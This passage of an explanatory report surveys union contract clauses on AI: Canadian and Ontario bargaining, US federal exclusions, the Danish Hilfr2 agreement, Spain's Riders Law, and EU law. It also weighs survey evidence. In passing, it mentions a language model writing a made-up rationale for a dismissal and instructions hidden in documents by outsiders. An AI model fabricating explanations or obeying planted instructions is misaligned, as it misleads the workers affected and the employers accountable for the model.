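In the current talks, PSAC is asking the government to agree to much more:

- Technological change must augment employees' work and not replace it.
- The employer may not use automated systems to "make or support" decisions on hiring, discipline or conditions of employment.
- The employer must limit electronic surveillance of performance and productivity.
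- Employees are not personally liable for an AI tool's errors or bias.
- Every employee gets continuing training.
- The employer must build up its own technical staff before it turns to outside technology companies.
- A national joint committee reviews risks to privacy, safety and psychological health.

The second proposal is far stricter than the St. Paul clause. In St. Paul, a manager may use an AI score as long as it isn't the only basis for a decision, whereas PSAC's wording would ban the score completely. It might also ban a program that removes duplicate job applications, so the government seems unlikely to agree without exceptions. The proposal on technical staff could matter most for how the AI itself behaves, because a clause can directly govern tools that the government builds.

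The union had made little visible progress by early December 2026. PSAC's *CRA bargaining* reports no progress at the tax agency after two rounds of mediation, in which protections against AI were one of four priorities. The operational services group declared an impasse on December 1, according to PSAC's *SV group declares impasse with Treasury Board*, but gave wages and demands for concessions as the reasons. PSAC's *PA bargaining* reports "some engagement" in administrative employees' talks in November, the first since those talks began in June 2025, but doesn't specify on what.

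The law may limit what the union could get from an arbitrator. It excludes certain subjects from awards, including the employer's organization and the assignment of duties, so the federal labor board (FPSLREB) had to decide whether it could include telework in an award for employees of Parliament. It held that telework doesn't always concern either subject. A clause on AI surveillance would probably pass the same test. A clause on which tasks the employer may give to software looks much more like the assignment of duties.

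The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) represents nearly 310,000 workers in Ontario, many of them in local government, schools and universities. It wants contracts to bar employers from collecting biometric data and from using facial recognition, emotion recognition or any "human behaviour manipulation tool". It also wants humans to keep control of AI and no decision about an employee to be made entirely by AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that CUPE's bargaining guide advises locals to go through the whole contract and strengthen it over several rounds, instead of relying on a single AI clause. For example, locals can use rules against contracting out to keep work from going to AI. This advice is sensible, given that Hollywood writers used their old campaign against unpaid work to oppose AI transcription.

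CUPE 3903, which represents teaching assistants and contract faculty at York University in Toronto, has made proposals on AI tools such as the university's YU Aura. By the fall, the local had spent almost 120 hours in bargaining meetings, according to *CUPE 3903 advances bargaining stage* (Alam, 2026), and a government conciliator was due to meet both sides on November 13.

### The Ontario hospital ruling

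The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) represents more than 200,000 workers and has been raising AI at almost every bargaining table in the province. Its president, JP Hornick, told Global News that the union did not want employers to introduce AI without giving workers a say (*Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards*, 2026). In August 2026, the union lost its most important case so far.

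Ontario hospital workers cannot legally strike. If talks fail, a board of arbitrators writes the disputed terms of the new contract. This is called interest arbitration, as distinct from grievance arbitration under an existing contract. Interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce the deal the two sides would have reached if the workers could have gone on strike.

The case covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals. OPSEU asked for a clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI, one of about 20 non-wage issues in the case. On August 17 a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston rejected the clause because it found that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

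The board also thought the duty would burden hospitals too much. According to Torontovka's *Профсоюзы госсектора Онтарио требуют внедрить меры защиты от ИИ на рабочих местах* (2026), the board reasoned that hospitals would find it almost impossible to give advance notice, because AI is now everywhere in high-tech medical equipment and is often proprietary technology owned by other companies.

This second reason is convincing only for some uses of AI. Suppose a manufacturer updates an MRI scanner with software that sharpens images. The hospital may not know that the software uses machine learning, and the technologist who operates the scanner may not notice any difference. Notices about every such update would overwhelm the union with paperwork. But if the hospital buys a program that assigns the technologists' shifts, it has chosen the program, knows what it does and could easily notify the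 union. A notice trigger like Politico's, limited to tools with a material effect on jobs, would have excluded the scanner update and included the scheduling program.

The board may have thought that the existing article already made this distinction. That would reconcile its two reasons, which otherwise conflict, because a hospital that can't give notice of AI under a new clause can't give it under an old one either. OPSEU didn't get its new clause, but if this reading is right, it can quote the board the next time a hospital introduces shift-planning software without notice and claims that the article was meant for machinery.

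Interest arbitration is a poor way to win a new kind of clause. A board that tries to imitate free bargaining will look for similar contracts that other unions have won, and few Canadian contracts mention AI. The Toronto letter of intent came too late for the hospital case but might help in the next one; the hospital contract expires on March 31, 2027. University staff who could strike got weak wording on AI within weeks of the award, while hospital workers who couldn't strike got none. Two cases prove little, but the difference fits the unions' complaint about arbitration.

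After an earlier hospital award, the Ontario Nurses' Association (ONA) rejected the "false promise that arbitration can deliver fairness without the right to job action", though it was not writing about AI. In September 2026, ONA began a constitutional challenge to the law that bars hospital and nursing-home staff from job action (ONA, 2026). If the challenge succeeds, hospital unions could strike for AI clauses, though few would probably strike over a notice requirement alone.

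### When a government withdraws the right to bargain

Unlike a private employer, which can't repeal the National Labor Relations Act, a government can change the law that makes its own contracts binding. It can do this one subject at a time, as Canada's Treasury Board attempted in its talks with administrative employees. PSAC reports that the board proposed to remove from bargaining the rules on job cuts, which would apply if AI software replaced union members. A separate directive would still protect employees who lost their jobs, but members could no longer bargain over improvements to it or vote on them.

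The US government went much further. The 1978 statute that gives federal employees bargaining rights lets the president exclude agencies whose primary function is intelligence, investigation or national security. On March 27, 2025, President Trump used this power to exclude many agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Department of Energy. By common estimates, around a million workers lost their bargaining rights. The order also covered the chief information officer's staff in every cabinet department, who do much of the work to introduce AI. It also authorized the Secretary of Transportation to exclude any part of that department, including the agency that employs the air traffic controllers, partly because the department needed a workforce that could adapt to new technology. The controllers' joint workgroup on spacing software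 therefore depends on the Secretary not using this power.

In August 2025 Veterans Affairs canceled its contracts with most of its unions, including the nurses' union. Kresge and colleagues excerpt a federal nurses' contract, evidently the one at Veterans Affairs, that promised nurses "predecisional involvement, as practicable" when research led to new technology across the system. That is close to the early role that Kaiser's unions wanted. The cancellation ended both the promise and the grievance procedure nurses could have used to enforce it.

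Federal judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the order for unions that had sued, but appeals courts suspended those rulings. The order was still in effect at the end of 2025 while the cases continued. That December the House of Representatives voted 231 to 195 to reverse it, but the bill also needed Senate approval. Even if the unions win completely, agencies will have had months to choose and install software without bargaining, and an agency that has built its work around a program will be reluctant to reopen the decision.

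## European agreements and the role of statute

In most of the European Union, employers have to inform and consult workers' representatives about major changes at work, even if no union has negotiated an AI clause. These duties come from statutes and older agreements, so a new AI clause can build on them.

European workers are often represented by both a union and a works council. The union negotiates a sector agreement with an employers' association. This agreement sets pay and conditions across an industry, including at many companies where few employees belong to the union. A company's employees elect the works council, which represents all of them, union members or not. A German works council cannot call a strike, but the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If they disagree, a conciliation board with a neutral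 chair decides. As a result, Germany's AI agreements are mostly company agreements. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an overview by the EU agency Eurofound, cites one at IBM that regulates how the group introduces, operates and expands AI systems.

Some older rules fit AI well. A Belgian national agreement from 1983 applies when an employer invests in new technology with significant collective consequences for jobs or working conditions. The employer must explain in writing what the technology is, why it is needed and what its social effects will be, and then consult employee representatives. The agreement covers AI without having to define it, and recent clauses in Belgian banking and insurance refer to it. But the employer only has to consult the representatives and can go ahead over their objections.

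### What 31 agreements cover

Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues wrote *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, and UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions. Between May and September 2023, they surveyed 148 union representatives in 32 countries, most of whom negotiate agreements themselves. They also collected 31 agreements with provisions on AI or algorithmic management, excluded one, and coded the topics that the other 30 covered.

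| Topic | Agreements |
|---|---:|
| Training on AI tools | 22 |
| Involving employees or unions when new technology arrives | 18 |
| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Complying with data protection law | 12 |
| Involving employees or unions in data protection | 11 |
| Monitoring and surveillance | 3 |
| Recruitment, work organization and assessment of workers | 1 |

The most common topics, such as training, limit AI the least. Almost any employer can agree to train people on a tool it has already decided to use. Only one agreement covered AI in hiring, organizing or assessing workers, although these are the uses in which software makes decisions about people. Of the 90 union representatives who answered the main questions, 68 percent were not yet bargaining over a right to challenge automated decisions but wanted to.

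Of the 90 respondents, 20 percent knew of an AI agreement in their organization or sector. When the researchers asked why there was no clause, the most common answer, given 17 times, was that discussion of AI had only just begun. Other reasons included the view that a clause was unnecessary for now or less urgent than other matters (12 answers), an employer's refusal to discuss AI (seven), a lack of information (five), a lack of power, resources or legislation (five), reliance on broader regulation instead (four), and not knowing enough about what AI the company used (three). Refusal may be underrepresented because employers can refuse only when a union has asked to discuss AI.

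The sample has serious limits. Respondents chose whether to take part, and France and Belgium supplied more than a quarter of them. Spain and Germany supplied 23 of the 30 agreements but only 11 of the 148 survey responses, so the agreements and the survey responses come largely from different countries. This may be why data protection was the leading topic in the agreements respondents described, while training was the leading topic in the coded ones. Manufacturing was the largest sector among the coded agreements, although the study is about services. All the data are from 2023, before the EU's main AI laws.

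Counting topics also reveals little about what a clause does. The agreement at the Spanish research center Tekniker has a long article on the right to disconnect, but it covers ignoring messages after work, which isn't specific to AI. A 2019 deal between the British union GMB and the delivery company Hermes did much more to specify how software behaves. According to Brunnerová and colleagues, Hermes had to change its automated payment system so that workers always received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them.

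A Norwegian national agreement requires companies to define the purpose of a new computer system and to hold discussions with the employees' shop stewards before using it for anything else. Such a rule would help clerks at Kaiser if the company began using a message-sorting program to measure their speed as well.

### Hilfr2 and decisions made by an algorithm

Hilfr is a Danish platform through which households book cleaners. Customers choose from the cleaners' profiles, and an algorithm gives well-reviewed profiles more exposure. Ilsøe and Bjerre report in *Collective bargaining on Danish cleaning platforms* that Hilfr approached the union 3F in 2018 to stand out from its competitors as a responsible employer. The first agreement between Hilfr and 3F made cleaners employees after 100 hours of work unless they opted out.

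Attempts to renegotiate the first agreement stalled for years. In 2020 Denmark's competition authority objected to minimum rates for the cleaners who were still freelancers. Employment status matters to bargaining because competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on a price as businesses fixing one. The parties then waited to see whether a planned EU directive would presume that platform workers are employees. It did, and in May 2024 they signed a second agreement, known as Hilfr2, under which every cleaner is an employee.

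The full text, Hilfr and 3F's *Collective agreement* (2024), has a section on AI with these main terms:

- **Notice.** Hilfr must tell employees when an algorithm has made a decision of importance to them. It must also tell them where algorithms decide, where they only inform human decisions, and what data it collects.
- **Explanation.** A decision that significantly affects an employee must come with full reasons, including the facts and considerations behind it and "how they have been weighed". Without these, the decision is invalid.
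- **Review.** Employees can challenge an algorithm's decision through the union, the labor-law system or the civil courts "as if they had been made by a human". The use of an algorithm may not put them at a disadvantage in the proceedings.
- **Data.** Hilfr needs a management reason to collect data about an employee. Apps that it requires on employees' phones may not collect data from the device, apart from employees' own messages to the platform.

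The agreement does not give cleaners a right to talk to a person about a decision or require a person to make it, and it expressly anticipates dismissal by algorithm.

Suppose a cleaner has worked through Hilfr for a year. After two customers complain that she arrived late, the software marks her profile for deletion and sends her a message citing a "low reliability score". Deleting a profile counts as dismissal, so Hilfr must first notify her in writing, in a language she understands, and give her two months' notice. During that time, the company may not change her profile in a way that reduces her chances of getting work.

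The message almost certainly fails the explanation rule because it doesn't identify the two bookings or show how the software weighed them against a year of good reviews. The dismissal is therefore invalid, and 3F wouldn't have to prove that the score was wrong. Hilfr2 specifies this consequence in advance, while most US clauses leave the remedy to an arbitrator. The cleaner would still need the union's help if Hilfr deleted her profile anyway.

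The rule also prevents Hilfr from dismissing anyone based solely on a model's score if nobody can reconstruct how the model weighed the facts. A language model could write a fluent explanation for every dismissal, but it might not match how the system reached its decision. The agreement requires Hilfr to state the considerations actually "relied on", so a made-up rationale would be a breach. To prove the breach, the union would probably need the system's records, which the agreement doesn't require Hilfr to keep.

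Now suppose the software leaves her profile online but moves it from the first page of search results to the third. She could lose most of her bookings without being told anything. She could argue that this was a decision significantly affecting her, while Hilfr could answer that the software had merely responded to a customer's search. Another section promises all employees "equal and fair access to customers", which helps her. But Ilsøe and Bjerre point out that an employer may struggle to guarantee fair treatment by an algorithm, because this requires detailed knowledge of how it works.

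Hilfr2 also gives 3F something close to a veto. If Hilfr wants to change the business model in a way that significantly affects employees, it must first reach an agreement with the union, and an arbitrator decides whether a change is significant. Under US law, an employer could act alone after an impasse. However, either side can cancel all of Hilfr2 with three months' notice. Individual cleaners would then keep its terms until Hilfr gave notice to each of them.

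Ilsøe and Bjerre see an advantage for Hilfr as well. The agreement focuses on the employer's responsibility for decisions rather than on technical descriptions of the algorithm, so managers can use algorithms freely as long as they answer for the results. That may be why the AI terms have lasted. In September 2025, a new company, Hilfr.dk, signed Hilfr and 3F's *Overenskomst 2025*, which has essentially the same AI section and runs until March 2028.

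Hilfr2 is much better evidence of what a clause can contain than of what unions can win. The employer asked for the first agreement, and its workforce is tiny. Ilsøe and Bjerre put it at about 40 in one passage and 60 to 70 in another. Few of the cleaners belong to 3F, many come from South America, and not all speak Danish. To reach them, the agreement lets 3F put a link on the platform to an online club where the cleaners can elect representatives and talk out of Hilfr's sight. When Ilsøe and Bjerre wrote, it was too early to evaluate how well the new digital rights worked.

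### Spain's Riders Law

Spain's Law 12/2021, known as the Riders Law, grew out of an agreement between the government, the two largest union confederations and the main employers' organizations. It presumes that delivery riders who work through platforms are employees. It also requires companies in every industry to tell workers' representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions or access to jobs.

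A Spanish union therefore doesn't have to win a clause to learn how shift-planning software works. The law gives it information but no say in what the software does. The information goes to workers' representatives, so an individual rider who wants to know why the app sent an order to someone else has to ask them.

The 2021 agreement between the delivery company Just Eat and Spanish unions shows how a contract can add to the law. It provides for an Algorithm Commission and requires the company to inform the commission and every employee about the digital tools used in their work. Workers must also know in advance whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, and the company may not use a chatbot conversation to discipline anyone. This last rule seems especially useful, because a rider who tells a chatbot about being late may not realize that the chatbot is creating a record.

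The Riders Law has not led to AI clauses across the economy. In 2023, two years after it passed, only 110 of 1,773 Spanish collective agreements regulated the introduction of new technologies, according to official figures cited by Eurofound. Fewer may have dealt with AI specifically. Since then, agreements in banking, insurance and several other sectors have added AI clauses. Progress may have been slow at first partly because a right to information helps only if representatives have the time and expertise to use it.

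### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect the roughly 43 million people who work through apps. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates automated decisions, including for people who really are self-employed.

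Bargaining and legislation influenced each other here. Ilsøe and Bjerre report that two ideas from the first Hilfr agreement, notice before deleting a profile and the removal of offensive comments, inspired parts of the directive. The directive's presumption of employment then shaped Hilfr2. On automated decisions, each offers something that the other lacks:

| Subject | Hilfr2 | Platform Work Directive |
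|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Full reasons for every significant decision | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions |
| Human contact | No right to it | A contact person who can discuss the decision |
| Review | Challenge through the union, the labor-law system or the courts | The platform must review the decision on request and reply within two weeks |
| Dismissal | An algorithm may decide, with full reasons | A person must decide |
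| Missing reasons | The decision is invalid | National law sets the penalty |

The directive and Hilfr2 together would best protect the cleaner with the low reliability score. Under the directive, a person would have to make any decision to dismiss her, and another person could explain it to her. Hilfr2 would invalidate the dismissal if the reasons were inadequate.

She doesn't have both yet. A directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), so Denmark and Spain missed it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had no draft bill when *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) described the upper house of parliament's call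 for one. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026).

In Denmark, the agreement currently has to work without the minimum protections the directive was supposed to provide. Hilfr's cleaners can enforce their right to an explanation because it is in a contract. Cleaners on platforms without an agreement have to rely on older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which entitle people to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

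Bronowicka and Kocher raise subcontracting as a further problem in German food delivery, and they support requiring platforms to employ riders directly. A subcontractor may have no control over the platform's app. Even if it agreed to Hilfr2's entire AI section, it might be unable to explain the app's decisions to the union.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to far more workplaces. Unlike a directive, it binds companies directly, without national laws to implement it. It also applies to the developers of AI systems, whom union contracts seldom bind.

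The Act classifies most AI for hiring, allocating tasks, monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk. Developers must design such systems to allow human oversight and keep logs automatically. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Some organizations, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The logging rule would help unions whose AI clauses, like the insurance handlers', don't require the employer to keep logs.

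Access to the evidence may still be difficult. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that dependence on a vendor's proprietary system can limit what employers and worker representatives can inspect. The Act requires developers to give employers instructions for using a high-risk system, but it doesn't give unions a general right to see the model's documentation. A union could bargain for access, for instance through a clause requiring the employer to buy only from vendors that agree to share the documentation.

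The Act also bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, employers have not been allowed to use it to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Canadian public employees are still trying to win a similar ban through bargaining. The Act's ban applies even where a union has agreed to the technology. In 2018, Italian unions signed an agreement with Partesa, a subsidiary of Heineken, on an app that responds to drivers' conduct and emotional states. If that app relied on biometric data, Partesa would now have to show that it used the app for safety reasons.

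The Act originally set August 2026 as the date its high-risk rules would start to apply to workplace systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. The Act expressly allows collective agreements that are more favorable to workers, so a union contract can include the same duties to inform workers, provide human oversight and keep logs. Those duties would bind the employer from the day it signed.

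## What the contracts limit, and what that shows about workers' wishes

Laws such as the AI Act set one minimum for every workplace, but a union and an employer can choose what to limit and how strictly. Most limits in union contracts concern five uses of AI: replacing people, using someone's work or likeness, publishing or deciding without human review, monitoring workers, and introducing tools without notice.

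The clauses vary widely in strictness. A ban forbids the use outright. A consent rule permits it if the person concerned agrees, and a payment rule permits it if the employer pays. A procedural rule requires the employer to do something first, such as give 60 days' notice or have an editor check the text. A duty to talk requires only a discussion. For example, Brown University must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them, according to AFT, but the clause doesn't require the university to change them.

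The table compares the main cases, along with ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, and Solid State Books, a bookseller in Washington, DC. A dash means that published accounts mention no such term.

| Contract | Replacing people | Using work or likeness | Acting without human review | Monitoring workers | Introducing tools without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers | Price | Talk | – | – | Talk |
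| Film and TV performers | Procedure; ban for some background work | Consent and price | – | – | Procedure |
| Video game performers | – | Consent and price | – | – | – |
| Performers in commercials | Price | Consent and price | – | – | – |
| Politico | Price | – | Procedure | – | Procedure |
| McClatchy (Washington and Idaho) | Ban | Ban | Procedure | – | – |
| Kaiser Permanente (Alliance) | Ban | – | Procedure | Procedure | Talk |
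| City University of New York | Ban | – | – | – | – |
| St. Paul schools | Ban | – | Ban | – | – |
| University of Michigan librarians | – | Consent | – | – | – |
| Hilfr | – | – | Procedure | Ban | Procedure |
| Just Eat (Spain) | – | – | – | Ban | Procedure |
| ZeniMax | – | – | – | – | Procedure |
| Solid State Books | Ban | – | – | Allowed | – |

These are prominent cases rather than a sample, so the number of entries in a column doesn't show how common a limit is. The differences between industries are more informative. Consent rules mostly protect something that belongs to an identifiable person, such as an actor's face or a librarian's voice. Prices are common in entertainment, where contracts already had a fee for each kind of work and negotiators only had to decide which fee applied. Bans on replacement mostly protect people in permanent jobs, and most of these bans forbid only layoffs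 or cuts in hours.

A ban can restrain employers less than a fee does. Under a ban on layoffs caused by AI, an employer can still leave jobs unfilled, and the union has to prove the reason for any layoff. An advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human actor owes a fee whatever its reasons.

### A displacement clause for seven booksellers

The seven union members at Solid State Books' H Street store ratified a three-year contract in July 2026. UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) reproduces its short displacement clause, which says AI may enhance the booksellers' work but not replace them. Under the clause, the store may not fire, lay off or demote anyone, or cut anyone's regularly scheduled hours, because it introduced or expanded AI.

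The protection for hours matters in a shop because an owner can reduce the payroll by shortening shifts. Suppose that software takes over stock ordering that took one bookseller ten hours a week. The contract bars the store from cutting those ten hours, though the store can have the bookseller serve customers instead. But if sales were also falling, the owner could attribute the cut to sales, and the union would face the same problem of proof as the journalists at McClatchy. The contract also raises minimum staffing, according to UFCW Local 400's *Solid State Books Workers Ratify New Contract* (2026). That rule could protect the booksellers better, since it applies whatever the owner's reason for cutting staff.

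The clause is much more permissive about monitoring. It recognizes that the store may use video surveillance and other electronic monitoring for purposes including safety and security, and in return the store makes a general promise to respect privacy. A count of contracts with monitoring terms would probably include this one, although it mostly confirms what the employer may do.

### What the contracts leave out

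Very few of these rules concern how an AI model itself behaves, including its honesty, refusals, autonomy and security. As far as published accounts show, none of the contracts in the table requires a model to admit when it is unsure, to refuse a manager's request to guess which employees support the union, to ask permission before it sends an email, or to ignore instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document.

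Some rules are partial exceptions. A human review rule limits what a model can do on its own, and Just Eat's riders must know whether they are talking to a chatbot. The film performers' contract has a security rule for replica files. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a guide for negotiators, lists cybersecurity among the topics that real clauses cover. But most of these rules govern what the employer does around the model, not how the model itself behaves.

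Perhaps workers don't mind how models behave. Union demands give this some support. If unions wanted rules on this and employers kept refusing, the rules should appear in opening proposals and then disappear, but neither the writers' 2023 demands nor the long list from Canada's federal employees contains one. But negotiators seldom ask for things they have no hope of getting, and Politico's journalists cared enough about false output to pursue a case for 21 months.

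Some of the people who build AI want limits on its use that go beyond protecting their own jobs and pay. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognize two unions. Their demands included ending the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military and restoring a commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google refused recognition but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service. Fortune (2026) reports that the unions would represent around 1,000 people, but general employees had not held a vote, so it is hard to know how many of them share the demands. The demands concern who may use the AI and for what, rather than whether a model tells the truth.

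The law is a better explanation for some of the gaps. A US employer can refuse to bargain over how honestly its software treats customers, because that is probably not a term of employment. It would find it harder to refuse to discuss an assistant that gives nurses invented drug doses, or one that sends messages in an employee's name, since the employee might be blamed. Employers sometimes sign rules that the law may not oblige them to discuss, as Politico did on journalistic ethics. Kaiser and its unions have discussed such matters voluntarily for decades, yet their AI agreement contains little about how a model should behave.

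Some rules may also be missing because the employer has no control over the model. An insurer that rents a language model can't retrain it to be more honest, but it can decide which files the model may open and whether a person has to approve each action. Lack of control therefore explains the missing rules on honesty and refusals much better than the missing rules on autonomy and security.

ZeniMax is a rough test case because its parent company, Microsoft, develops AI. In December 2023 its quality-assurance testers won an AI agreement that CODE-CWA, a campaign to organize technology and game workers, announced as the first at a big US technology company. It commits the company to AI that is fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. "Reliable and safe" is about as close as anything in the table comes to a rule on a model's behavior. But Insurance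 Journal (2023) reports that Microsoft had announced all six principles before the agreement. An arbitrator would also struggle to decide whether a chatbot that reported a nonexistent software bug had violated them.

The employer's firmer duties are to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to negotiate over the effects on request. The Communications Workers of America's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2025), which covers the full contract, adds that AI must be "human centered" and that a labor-management committee will discuss it. Axios says the contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them, but the union's summary lists no ban on replacing workers.

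So even an employer that builds AI signed a contract with no detailed rules on how AI behaves. This is only one case, and game testers may have had little reason to ask for such rules. One tester, Dylan Burton, said in 2023 that it was hard to say how AI might affect their work. Such rules are probably also missing because many negotiators wrote their clauses before they had much experience of AI that acts on its own, as Burton's remark suggests. Kresge, who studies technology clauses at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Technically's *Automation meets arbitration* that agreements are becoming more specific and more closely tied to particular systems. If so, later contracts may include some rules on how models behave.

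The law and employers' lack of control probably explain why the contracts lack rules on honesty and refusals. They do much less to explain the lack of rules on autonomy and security, where timing and low priority seem more important. The contracts give no good reason to think workers would be indifferent about these issues if asked.

### Inventories of clauses

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) provides a searchable inventory of far more clauses than the table can hold. Its technology provisions come from more than 175 US agreements, drawn from a review of more than 500. These figures don't show that about a third of American union contracts cover AI, because nothing suggests that the 500 contracts are a random sample, and the inventory includes long-standing provisions on technology in general. In an earlier paper, Kresge found that the most common right for unions was advance notice of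 new technology.

The WageIndicator Foundation has a database of more than 3,000 agreements from 75 countries, according to WageIndicator's *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors*. Its staff annotate the agreements and code the clauses on AI, data protection and monitoring, which makes it possible to compare countries and industries. The size of the database is less useful for estimating how many workers have an AI clause, because the foundation can code only the agreements it obtains, and one agreement may cover seven people while another covers a whole industry.

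Two smaller collections are meant for negotiators. One is a hub run by Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions. It grew from about 140 clauses in April 2023 to more than 500, according to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*. The hub covers many digital subjects, including telework, and unions can submit clauses, so some of the growth may reflect more submissions rather than more bargaining. The other is a database of 23 agreements from UNI Europa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which also published the study of 31 European agreements.

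None of these collections shows whether employers follow the clauses. A member of the research team says in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* that even the best AI agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

### What union members report

To estimate how many union members have such protections, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members through YouGov in January and February 2025. The results appear in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The survey covered electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers, not AI in general, so an actor whose contract had strong terms on digital replicas but none on monitoring should have reported no provision.

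Members could select which of six duties their contract placed on the employer, from notifying workers about a new tool to letting them dispute decisions based on the data. They could also answer "none of the above" or "don't know".

In all, 38 percent reported at least one provision, and 42 percent didn't know whether they had any. Notice was the most common provision, at 23 percent, followed by an explanation of how the employer will use the data, at 18 percent. The report concludes that most members lack such provisions or believe they lack them, but only about 20 percent said that their contract had none. If the members who gave a definite answer were right, the true share with a provision is between 38 and 80 percent, depending on how many of the "don't know" group have one.

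Hertel-Fernandez also compared contracts of different ages, using the 985 members who remembered when their union had last negotiated. Equitable Growth's *Appendix* gives the figures:

| Contract last negotiated | Respondents | Reported at least one provision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 or earlier | 158 | 51.5% |
| 2022 | 173 | 22.7% |
| 2023 | 253 | 30.8% |
| 2024 or 2025 | 401 | 36.0% |
| All | 985 | 34.7% |

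This is odd, since one would expect growing concern about monitoring software to lead to more provisions in newer contracts. The gap between the oldest group and the others is probably too large to be chance. Members may have had longer to learn about an old contract, but Hertel-Fernandez doubts that this fully explains the gap, because some provisions were also common in the newest contracts. Members might also misremember dates, or mistake an old rule about cameras for one about automated tools. We can't tell which of these explanations are right without the contracts themselves.

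Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a provision, and so were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. Both differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, union and members' characteristics. Unions that prepare to strike don't always have to do so. The screen performers won their 2026 terms without a strike, as People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* points out, although their 2023 strike may have influenced the studios.

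### Why the link with understanding doesn't prove cause

The survey's most encouraging result is that members who reported a contract provision agreed more strongly that they understood how tracking tools affected their job and that they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they scored 0.76 points higher on understanding and 1.03 points higher on input. After adjustment for demographics, industry and union, the differences were still large, at 0.55 and 0.75 points.

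The provisions may have given workers more understanding and influence, but Hertel-Fernandez states that the results are not causal, and the pattern has several other possible explanations.

The most serious problem is that the same person reported both the contract's terms and their own understanding. Two people in one warehouse could work under the same contract but answer differently. A shop steward who has read the contract and asked managers about the cameras reports a notice provision, a good understanding and some input. A worker who started last month answers "don't know" about the contract and "disagree" to the statements about understanding and input. Their answers would make contract provisions appear to have more effect, even though the same provisions cover both workers.

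The comparison does seem to include people like the new employee. Only about 950 members could answer the question about their contract, but the calculations use between 1,286 and 1,466 people, so they must include several hundred who didn't know and were apparently counted as having no provision. The analysis partly compares members who know their contract with members who don't.

Causation could also run the other way, if workers who already have a say over technology use it to demand a clause. Or a strong local union might separately produce both the clause and the workers' sense of influence, by winning good contracts and making managers listen. Adjusting for the national union doesn't rule this out, because locals of the same national union can differ in strength.

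A better study would code the actual contracts and survey the same workers before and after a new clause took effect, alongside similar workers whose contract didn't change. It should also measure more than understanding and influence. In the 2025 survey, notice was linked with both, while limits on what data the employer could collect had no apparent link with either. This doesn't mean that notice is better, because a clause that keeps cameras out of a break room protects even employees who have never heard of it.

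### Why a clause is weak evidence of a wish

The Economic Policy Institute argues that workers are best placed to identify the protections they need and that unions enable them to win those protections. But whether a clause gets into a contract also depends on what it costs the employer, so contracts are an imperfect record of what workers want.

Suppose 240 of the 300 claims handlers at the insurance company want to stop software from timing their work, and each would give up $300 a year for that. The company values the timing data at $500 per handler, so it refuses. Only 60 handlers worry about AI layoffs, but the company isn't planning any, so it agrees to ban them without asking for anything in return. Someone who inferred the handlers' priorities from the finished contract would wrongly conclude that they cared more about layoffs than about being timed.

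UPTE, a union of technical and professional staff, surveyed its members at the University of California before negotiating a contract for 23,000 workers. *Learn more about our contract with the University of California* groups the resulting priorities into fair pay, work-life balance, job security and career advancement. AI is not a separate category, though members who fear it might well have chosen job security.

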